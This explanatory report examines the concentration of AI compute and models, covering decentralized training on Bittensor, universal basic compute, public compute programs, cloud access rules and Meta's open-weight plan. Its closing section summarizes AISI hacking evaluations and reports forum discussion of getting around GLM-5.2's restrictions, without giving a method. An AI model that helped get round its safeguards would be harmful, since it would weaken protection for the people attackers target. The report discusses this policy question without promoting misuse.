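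*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using this approach to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. Each site trained for 30 steps between exchanges of updates, which it compressed by a factor of more than 146. Anyone could join without approval, and a computer called a validator scored contributions by testing whether each update improved the model. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) notes that Llama 2 dates from 2023.

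More than 70 participants contributed to the run, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. A month would cost about $36,000, so very few people could afford to take part, although the run was in principle open to everyone.

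Ordinary owners can join if the network splits the model so that each machine holds only a piece. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. No contributor ever held all the weights, so none could take the model. But contributors can use it only through the network, so they depend on the network as customers of a closed model depend on its owner.

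Covenant-72B appears to be the largest model that an open network had fully trained by late 2026. Developers have also tested training on larger models. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, but its developers trained it for only two days, on 48 chips they had rented themselves and with a thousandth as many tokens as Covenant-72B. In May another team demonstrated training a model with 176 billion parameters across four sites, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*. In April BlockEden.xyz reported that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter run. In August that network produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I*, which has only 8.6 billion parameters but scored 75.3% on MMLU, higher than Covenant-72B.

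A rough rule puts training compute at six calculations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B this gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³,

about a twentieth of the level at which Sanders's bill would cover a model. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest open training network had about a 300th of the computing speed of a leading data center. Open training runs were growing 20-fold a year, though, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

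Epoch AI doubts that open networks will compete with large companies in AI training, because they would have to attract enormous amounts of hardware. All of Bitcoin's mining equipment and sites are worth about $30 billion, roughly the cost of one of today's largest AI data centers. Large companies can also use the same training methods as open networks. Google DeepMind (2026) has used them to combine its own chips over links no faster than the internet, so a training run can be spread across many places and still have a single owner.

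### Who controls Bittensor

Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. Bittensor is divided into subnets, each with its own task. Validators score the work on each subnet, and their scores count for more when they and their backers have staked (deposited) more TAO. Relying on validators solves Pearl's problem, but it gives the largest depositors the most power over who gets paid.

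Lui and Sun (2025) found in *Bittensor Protocol* that the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake in the typical Bittensor subnet. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Validators' rewards closely followed their stakes, while miners' rewards were only weakly linked to the quality of their work. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, and their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed its rules. The number of wallets also doesn't match the number of people, since one person can have several wallets and a validator can hold deposits from many backers.

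Control of Bittensor's software is even more concentrated. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, one foundation runs all the computers that approve new blocks, and three unnamed employees of another foundation hold the keys needed to change the system. A senate of the largest stakeholders must approve the employees' proposals. Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves has published a plan to fully decentralize the network by about December 2027.

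In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company that had trained the model, left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" and accused Steeves of controlling the three key holders and cutting off payments to the company's subnets, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Steeves denied that he could suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The key arrangement supports Dare's complaint that a few people could change the rules, but it does not show that Steeves directed them. Steeves later helped develop Teutonic-I on the subnet that Covenant AI had left.

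Covenant AI could leave Bittensor, but it could not take the network's miners or payment system with it. It had already published the weights of Covenant-72B, so the model does not depend on the network.

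## Giving people or institutions a share of AI compute

People have to supply a chip to join an open computing network. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested instead giving everyone computing time on machines that companies own and run. Governments already do this on a small scale for researchers and startups, and some legal scholars want to require cloud companies to do it too.

### Altman's universal basic compute

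On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman wondered whether universal basic compute might suit the future better than universal basic income. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, each person would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute" and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. OpenAI had not built GPT-7, and TechSpot noted that Altman gave no further detail.

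In July 2025 Sam Altman described to the comedian Theo Von an idea for sharing AI compute worldwide. It would divide part of the world's AI capacity, measured in tokens, equally among everyone on Earth. People could use their tokens, sell them or pool them, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. Altman said a monthly check would not be good for people, and that he would rather own a share of something that grows.

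Sam Altman suggested giving everyone "one trillion tokens," according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. Today's chips can't produce nearly that many. If the world had 31 million H100-equivalents, each producing 10,000 tokens a second nonstop, making a trillion tokens for each of 8.2 billion people would take more than 800 years. Altman called the idea crazy, so the number is best read as a guess about a much richer future.

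Altman's later remarks are less specific. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks quotes him as favoring collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". In March 2026 he told a conference that people would buy intelligence from companies like his "on a meter", as they buy electricity, according to IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*. OpenAI's policy paper the next month, as quoted in Noema, said that taking part in the AI economy should depend on useful, affordable AI and not on access to the most powerful models. People given a share on those terms might get a share of a weaker model.

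A grant of compute protects people against a rise in its price, which cash does not. Suppose one person gets $100 a year and another gets 33 hours a year on a chip, worth about the same at a rent of $3 an hour. Chip rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. After a rise of that size, to $3.90 an hour, the $100 would buy only 26 hours, while the second person would still have 33. A compute grant would also remain useful if AI companies stopped selling chip time because they found it more profitable to use all their chips themselves. However, a person who needs to pay for housing can spend cash at once but has to find a buyer for chip time.

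Altman described a slice of compute as owning part of AI's productivity, but the holder would only have a right to use the machines, without the profits or vote that come with a company share. Any hour of computing time that nobody uses is lost.

### How large an equal slice would be

If the world has *C* H100-equivalents and *P* people, each person's equal slice is

1,440 × *C* / *P*

minutes of one chip a day, because a day has 1,440 minutes. With the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 and 8.2 billion people, the slice is about three and a half minutes. Keeping 100,000 chips running around the clock, enough for a large training run, would take the slices of about 41 million people, roughly the population of Canada.

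The combined peak speed of all AI chips ever sold grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI data cited in the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The earlier total was about 12 million H100-equivalents, so the later one was about 31 million.

| Who shares what | H100-equivalents | Slice per person per day | People needed for 100,000 chips |
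|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares all chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 3.5 minutes | 41 million |
| Everyone shares all chips sold by mid-2026 | 31 million | 5.4 minutes | 26 million |
| Everyone shares 5% of the mid-2026 total | 1.6 million | 16 seconds | 530 million |
| Americans share the 72% that goes to the United States | 22 million | 95 minutes | 1.5 million |

The first two rows assume that governments or companies hand over every chip, including those that now run search engines and hospital software. They also count chips not yet installed. If installation takes two quarters, only about 20 million were running in mid-2026, and each person's daily share would still have been three and a half minutes. The third row is closer to Altman's 2025 version, which would divide only part of the total.

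The last row shows how much each person's share depends on who divides the compute. Most of the chips are in the United States and controlled by American companies, and no world authority could make those companies share them. If the United States ran a program for its own residents, each would get about an hour and a half a day, while the other 7.9 billion people would get less than two minutes each from the chips elsewhere.

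A 100,000-chip run is also becoming small relative to the largest data centers. A single site first reached that size in September 2024, and the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, the largest site had about 800,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026. Matching it would take the combined slices of about 210 million people, roughly the population of Brazil.

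### Why people would sell or pool their slices

A nurse who gets five and a half minutes of chip time a day would have about 33 hours a year. At $3 an hour, that is worth about $100, the price of five months of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. She might use part of it to ask a model questions, but she couldn't train a useful model with it. If she had no use for the rest, it would make sense for her to sell it.

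Bitcoin miners with small machines join pools for steadier income. Holders of compute shares would have a stronger reason to pool, since most valuable uses need thousands of chips at once. Brokers could buy shares in bulk, as Russian dealers bought privatization vouchers. Cloud companies could offer to manage shares as the default option. Universities or medical charities could collect donated compute time, as Altman imagined, and a union or city could combine its members' shares and let the members vote on how to use them.

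Frontier labs would be the buyers with the most money. The five largest used between 38% and half of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If everyone received an equal share and three in five people sold theirs to these labs, the labs would control 60% of the compute, more than before the program. The scheme would then work much like a cash payment to recipients, financed by a tax on chips.

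A government could forbid resale to prevent this, but the ban would be expensive. Dividing 31 million H100-equivalents equally would distribute computing time worth about $800 billion a year at $3 an hour. If half the holders left their slices idle, they would waste $400 billion of it. Amina would lose her $100, and a student who needed 50 slices could not buy the rest from neighbors who didn't want theirs.

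The ban would also be hard to enforce. A company could pay people to run its jobs on their accounts, which would look like ordinary use from the outside. When Czechoslovakia outlawed trade in voucher points, agents still bought them at low prices from people who had no legal market where they could check the price.

Governments could instead let people sell their compute time for a month or so at a time, but never their right to future time. Income would stay evenly spread, but the same few buyers could still end up with most of the compute every month. Capping how much any one buyer could acquire would address that more directly, but sellers would get a lower price, and large buyers might try to evade the cap through partner companies, as Czech funds did.

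### What holders control when a company owns the data center

Nearly all the compute given out would run in data centers owned by a hyperscaler, one of its rivals or a state. The operator could close a recipient's account or forbid some kinds of work in its terms. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) calls this private governance, meaning that a company's contract settles matters that the people affected have little power to negotiate. In his view, the danger is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can review them. Universal basic compute from one company would probably meet all four conditions, especially if people came to depend on it for income.

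The operator could also change what a slice provides without making it smaller. If Amina's slice is credit for a particular model, the developer decides how much computing each answer uses. A new version that needs twice as much would halve the number of answers she gets, and the developer could withdraw the old version. A right to raw chip time would be safer, because she could run an open-weight model of her choice and keep using it even if a developer changed its own model.

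Even a share of raw chip time needs a careful definition, because chips differ in capacity. Epoch AI rated chips by how many requests they could handle at once from AI agents, which keep long histories in memory. On this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does as much as eight of its H200s, though its advantage in peak speed is far smaller, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. An operator that owed people "five minutes of a chip" could therefore serve them on old H200s and keep the GB300s for paying customers. The measure is uncertain, since a GB300 reached only about half its calculated rate in a test with a real model.

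Chips lose value quickly too. New ones have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. If rents fall at the same rate, a fixed amount of time on today's chips is worth

$100 / 1.3^*t*

after *t* years, or about $46 after three years and $27 after five. A jump in rents like the one in early 2026 can hide the decline for a while.

Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that Epoch AI expects the number of AI chips to grow about tenfold by the end of 2028. A person whose allotment stayed at five and a half minutes would then have about a tenth of an equal share. To keep shares equal, the grant would have to be a percentage of the current stock of chips, and somebody would have to keep taking that percentage from companies that had just paid for new ones.

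Weeks objects that compute credits from companies would replace citizenship with dependence on those companies, and that real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes. A reader comment on Slashdot argues that a supplier of chatbots naturally likes a program that guarantees it customers, just as farm lobbies like food aid. Buying a $100 slice each year for each of 340 million Americans would cost the US government $34 billion a year, about two thirds of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The objection is weaker if people can spend their slices with any provider, but then the program is close to a cash grant that can be spent only on AI.

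### Public programs that allocate compute

Governments have so far given compute to institutions rather than to every citizen. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It pays for part of researchers' access to commercial clouds and federal computers, and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft have donated credits. Researchers submit proposals, and reviewers decide who gets computing time. The pilot had supported several hundred research teams by the end of 2025.

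Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* reports that the full program's planners estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the six-year budget would have covered about 19 days of that spending. As an example of how far universities had fallen behind, the newsletter notes that in early 2024 Stanford had a few hundred H100s, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year.

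Europe's public supercomputers are larger than anything a single university owns. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys them together with national governments, and the European Union gets a share of the computing time equal to its share of the cost. Scientists compete for time through calls for proposals, while startups and small companies can apply for free time to develop AI. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. At the end of that year, OpenAI had more than 70 times as much compute as JUPITER.

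In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. If each chip matched Google's seventh-generation TPU, which equals 2.3 H100s, the five would have about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, two thirds of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI will probably have several times its end-of-2025 compute by the time Europe has built them. Private companies would put up most of the money, so the gigafactories would be less public than JUPITER, and investors would expect paying customers.

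Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, India subsidizes rented compute instead of buying its own. Private data center companies supply the chips, and the state pays up to 40% of the rent for startups, researchers and students. By 2025 the program offered about 38,000 chips at an average of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The companies own and operate the machines, but the state decides who gets the subsidized hours.

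Officials chose one Indian startup, Sarvam AI, to build a national model and allocated it about 4,000 of these chips for six months, more than a tenth of the pool. In February 2026 it presented a 105-billion-parameter model. If India had divided the same pool among its 1.4 billion people, each would have had about two seconds of chip time a day. A public program can spread compute thinly or concentrate enough of it for someone to train a large model, but concentrating it gives officials considerable power over who becomes a leading developer.

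Public compute has also helped groups that no company directs. Volunteers in the BigScience workshop trained openly licensed language models on public supercomputers (Garrido-Merchán, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The best known, BLOOM, was released in 2022 with 176 billion parameters, and anyone could download it. Commercial models soon overtook it, partly because the group had no comparable allocation of compute for a successor.

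Garrido-Merchán treats NAIRR and EuroHPC as examples of pooled compute and judges such pools by Elinor Ostrom's principles. Ostrom won a Nobel prize for studying how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Compute resembles these resources because when one researcher uses an hour on a chip, nobody else can use that hour. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear limits on who may draw from the pool, monitoring of use, penalties that start small, and a say in the rules for most of the people they affect. Garrido-Merchán expects problems with members who take without contributing and with the cost of hardware.

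The public programs have clear limits and some monitoring, but agencies set the rules and users mostly just apply for computing time. A cooperative would come closer to Ostrom's model. Universities or small companies could jointly own a cluster and elect its managers, and members who wasted their hours could lose some of them. The cluster would be much smaller than a hyperscaler's, but its members would both use and control the chips.

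Marciniak warns that commercial cloud credits can steer researchers toward topics that suit the provider's platform and make their results harder to reproduce. A team that studies the safety of a company's models also has a conflict of interest if that company donates the team's compute. Hyperdimensional supported the NAIRR pilot's use of private clouds but argued that the government should eventually own the machines, because renting costs much more in the long run.

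American states have also tried to provide public compute. New York has built Empire AI, mostly for research. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that included CalCompute, a public cloud for startups, researchers and community groups. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*. The article notes that OpenAI's 2026 paper then proposed a "Right to AI" with similar aims, but acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state, instead of Congress, writing the rules. Hyperdimensional had made a related criticism of CalCompute, arguing that California would favor its own researchers and other states would then bid against it for scarce chips. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law that set up a group to plan CalCompute.

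### Access duties for cloud companies

A government could also leave the data centers in private hands and regulate who gets to use them. In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026), Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, argues that promises to put powerful AI in everyone's hands mean little while the same companies decide how to allocate compute. She draws on Ithiel de Sola Pool, who wrote in the 1980s that free speech over new networks might require the owners of the wires to carry everyone's messages. Her proposals apply this approach to the cloud:

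- Cloud companies would have to serve customers without discriminating between them, and connect with other providers where necessary.
- Public bodies would own some compute, and companies building data centers might have to set aside "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, local governments and schools.
- Companies would disclose how much capacity they control, who receives it, including their own divisions, and on what terms.

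American law has imposed similar requirements on other industries. It required railroads and telephone companies to carry all customers on equal terms, and cable companies to reserve channels for public, educational and government programs.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, supports several of these measures, along with price limits and rules separating a company's cloud business from its other businesses. It argues that antitrust lawsuits take years and fix one abuse at a time, whereas access rules apply from the start. It also argues that open-weight models are unlikely to solve the problem, because the people who run them would still depend on a cloud market that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate.

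A duty not to discriminate would help a startup that rents compute from a competitor. A cloud company that also develops models could not charge the startup more than its other customers or give it lower priority. But the duty would not increase the supply of chips. Suppose a company has 100 chips free, and a startup and a university want 50 each while a frontier lab wants 200, all at the posted price. If everyone gets the same fraction of their request, the lab receives about 67 chips and the others about 17 each. If the company raises the price until demand matches supply, the lab may take all 100. The duty would protect small users from unfair refusals, but it would not give them more money to buy compute.

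Set-asides would do more to spread use. Goodman doesn't name a percentage. The five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Setting aside 2% of their compute would provide 284,000 H100-equivalents, about 12 times the capacity of JUPITER. At $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would be worth roughly $7.5 billion a year, nearly three times the six-year budget proposed for NAIRR. A public body would still have to choose among applicants, since a chip, unlike a cable broadcast, can't serve everyone at once. Companies would try to recover the cost from paying customers, or might build in countries without the rule. They might also assign their oldest chips to the public share, so the law would need to define the share by performance rather than the number of chips.

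The duty to serve everyone also conflicts with safety. A cloud company should be able to refuse a customer who is preparing a cyberattack, but any exception that allows this gives the company an excuse to refuse others. Giving customers reasons for a refusal and a quick independent appeal would limit abuse, though a small customer with a good case might run out of money before winning.

Critics of early regulation say that AI changes too fast for such rules. The law review article replies that the industry's basic structure is fairly stable even though its products change quickly. That has held up reasonably well for chip ownership, since the hyperscalers still own most of the chips, but less well for the cloud market, where CoreWeave and SpaceX have become important suppliers of computing power to frontier labs. A threshold based on how much compute a company rents out would adapt better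 than a rule naming today's three largest clouds, which would already miss both companies.

Disclosure would be the cheapest of Goodman's measures and would make the others easier to enforce. If companies object that exact figures would reveal their plans to competitors, regulators could collect the details in confidence and publish totals after a delay. Nobody outside the companies knows who uses the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's estimates for the frontier labs are too rough to show whether a cloud company is favoring its own lab.

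## Open-weight models and Meta's plan to give everyone superintelligence

Only one user can have a given hour of chip time, but a developer can copy a finished model for any number of people at almost no cost. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that AI companies should give everyone superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability. He thinks this would be safer than trusting a few careful companies or governments with it. Meta plans to do this by offering AI agents that run on its own servers and by publishing the weights of some models. Meta would keep control of the agents, but nobody can take back published weights.

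### Why Zuckerberg expects rivals to check one another

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. People want different things, so the system would have to put some people's values ahead of others', however good its makers' intentions. He prefers the approach of democratic constitutions, in which people and institutions with competing interests limit one another.

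He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he argues, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. He makes the same argument about hacking. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

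Zuckerberg applies the same argument to the risk of AI escaping human control. Billions of agents, each serving a different person, would check one another, and models from several competing labs would provide a further check. On this view, the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

The lawyer example is his most persuasive, but it relies on there being a court. A judge hears both sides, applies the same rules to each and can correct a mistake on appeal, and the loser usually survives to bring another case. Hacking has no judge, and a successful biological attack could kill people before anyone could respond.

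### What Meta would still control

Under Zuckerberg's plan, everyone would have an agent that works around the clock on their health, money, relationships and projects. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people. Those who wanted more compute would bid for it in an auction. He says the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people value most. He also promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information.

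People would only be able to use these agents. Meta would own the data centers and decide how much compute the free version gets, and it could replace the model or close an account. Zuckerberg says the agents would follow each person's goals instead of the company's, within legal and safety limits, but Meta would set those limits. The private mode would protect users' secrets without giving them any say over the service.

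Zuckerberg writes that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is released. Meta is therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and to review each release against them. This is a limited check on management, because Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares give him the largest say in who the directors are.

Meta's record also gives reasons for doubt. Frazier (2026), in *Manifesto Destiny*, sympathizes with Zuckerberg's aims but recalls that the company, then called Facebook, let users vote on some of its policies in 2009 and later dropped the system. It then created an Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post, but Frazier thinks the board has largely fallen short.

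A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban an abusive user or repair a safeguard, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute.

Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, on the day the essay came out, and those of the much larger Muse Spark Open in October. It kept the weights of a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, private. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Selling access to a closed model differs from hiding it, which Zuckerberg warned against, but Meta still gives outsiders full control only of its weaker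 models.

### Equal access with unequal compute

Even if everyone could use the same model, people with more compute could get more out of it. Suppose a tenant sues a landlord, and both use the same superintelligent AI lawyer. The tenant's free account allows one hour of chip time, while the landlord's firm buys 1,000 hours. The firm's agents can read every earlier case, test hundreds of arguments against a simulated judge and prepare a reply to anything the tenant might say.

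The extra 999 hours may not matter much. If the tenant has one decisive argument and her agent finds it in ten minutes, the landlord's spending will not defeat it. She would also be better off than a tenant today who has no lawyer. Equal access would therefore narrow the gap more in simple cases than in complicated ones, where each extra hour of work can still find something useful.

Zuckerberg's own argument relies on unequal compute. He expects the police and the military to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more compute and can get more intelligence out of the same models. By the same reasoning, a large company with more compute than its customers would stay ahead of them.

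The auction would not correct this. Suppose Meta offers 100 hours of chip time, 50 students each want one hour and would pay up to $2, and a bank wants 80 hours and would pay up to $10 an hour. The bank gets its 80 hours, and only 20 students get theirs. If the bank wants 100 hours, no student gets any. A bid depends on how much money someone has as well as how much the compute would help them, so the auction would allocate compute to "whatever people collectively find most valuable" only if rich people's preferences count for more.

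Competition for that compute is likely to increase. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold, though it warned that the two are hard to compare. In April fewer than 3% of American households paid for an AI subscription, according to a bank survey that Frazier cites. Most people would therefore depend on the free version, and Meta would decide how much free use to offer while paying customers competed for the same chips.

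In her response to Zuckerberg's essay, Goodman proposes regulating cloud companies. Her central criticism is that he discusses who controls models and applications but not who controls the machines they run on. Zuckerberg admits that compute will always be finite, and says Meta, other labs and cloud companies should build enough to commit most of it to people's own goals. Those companies would then decide how to divide it. Goodman sums up his position as "trust us" and notes that he treats government tyranny as the threat to freedom while saying little about private power.

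Her criticism is strongest against the hosted agents, since a person who relies on one depends on Meta for both the model and the chips. With open weights, users no longer depend on a single company for the model. Goodman quotes David Widder and colleagues, who argue that scarce, concentrated compute undermines claims that open models make AI democratic. Their argument is too sweeping, because several cloud companies can offer the same open model and compete on price. At least seven offer Muse Spark Open, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*, and users can switch between them without changing models.

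### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured in early 2026 was slightly longer than the roughly three months it found in October 2025. Newer evidence points to a similar gap. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures the time between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well. By this measure, most open models are two to six months behind, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

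The Chinese company Moonshot was near the short end of that range in November 2026, when its Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a 64-day-old version of Anthropic's Claude. By December 3 Anthropic had released a stronger version, which led Kimi 368 to 337 on the same index. The gap narrows when an open-weight developer publishes a model and widens until the next one, so a single figure for the gap can mislead.

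The estimated lag depends on the choice of test as much as the date. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide. Moonshot's own results also vary by test. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists a score of 65.7% for Kimi on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a version of that test with scientific tasks, Kimi scored 38.1% and Astra 68.1%.

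### Who makes the models and who can run them

A few Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes these figures from a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. Closed models still received 96% of spending on models at OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

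American companies, including Meta, have since released open models of their own. Nvidia and the startup Reflection did so in October, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. But anyone who wants a strong open model next year will depend on a handful of companies choosing to publish one, and Meta's decision about Muse Wonder shows how easily a company can decide not to. People can keep the weights they already have, but those models will soon fall behind if nobody releases newer ones.

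The largest models also need expensive machines. Each answer uses only some of a model's parameters, but the computer has to keep all of them in memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each cuts this to 1.4 terabytes, still far more memory than a home computer has.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | What can run it | Main limit in the license |
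|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | A group of data center chips | Hosting companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue need Moonshot's agreement |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | Two linked high-end Apple desktops | Hosting companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue need Meta's agreement |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | One personal computer | None on revenue |

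Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the Kimi license, and Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* describes the license for Muse Spark Open. Under these licenses, Moonshot AI and Meta keep some control over which large businesses may sell access to their models. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses a license without a revenue limit.

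Running Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with the usual software takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Mozilla's setup for serving customers lists 64 or more. Renting even the eight older chips that each Covenant-72B participant needed costs about $36,000 a month, so a private copy of Kimi is realistic for a university or a company but not for most individuals.

People with modest hardware get a much weaker model. On one general index, Mozilla's best open model that fits a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits a single chip scored 23 points below. The two Apple desktops are an exception, because they let a small business or a rich hobbyist run a model with 816 billion parameters.

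Businesses also find closed models easier to use. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79% of the about 1,400 developers Mozilla surveyed used open models, but only 51% of those users got them into finished products, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap more to a shortage of tools and trust than to the models' performance.

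### Hacking when both sides have the same tools

The spread of strong Chinese models led American companies to take sides. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, reports suggested that US officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

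Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a company statement that he opposes a ban because criminals would ignore it and it would mainly protect American companies from competition. But he rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Anthropic sells closed models and Meta has trailed its main rivals, so each company's position suits its business, and the evidence on hacking is a better guide than either position.

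AISI compared open and closed models in 2026 on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. One attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-defended company.

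CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but found it well behind the strongest closed American models. Defenders who can use those models therefore have a head start of several months. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months, which suggests that the head start remains.

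Mozilla got early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. This supports Zuckerberg's belief that AI can make software safer. But Mozilla had a model that most attackers did not, so its success is evidence for giving defenders access first rather than for releasing the same tool to everyone at once.

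A published repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the weakness was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If a hospital installs repairs 30 days after publication, it is exposed for five days when attackers need 25 days to build an attack, and for 29 days when AI cuts their work to one day. Even with the same AI, the hospital can be slow, because its staff have to test each update before installing it on machines that patients depend on.

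Supporters of open weights point to Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models. It used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, which a hospital cannot do, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The case shows that an open model can help in an emergency, but Hugging Face has expert staff that most hospitals lack.

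Evidence of actual crimes committed with open models is more limited. In June a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions show interest but don't establish that any attacks succeeded.

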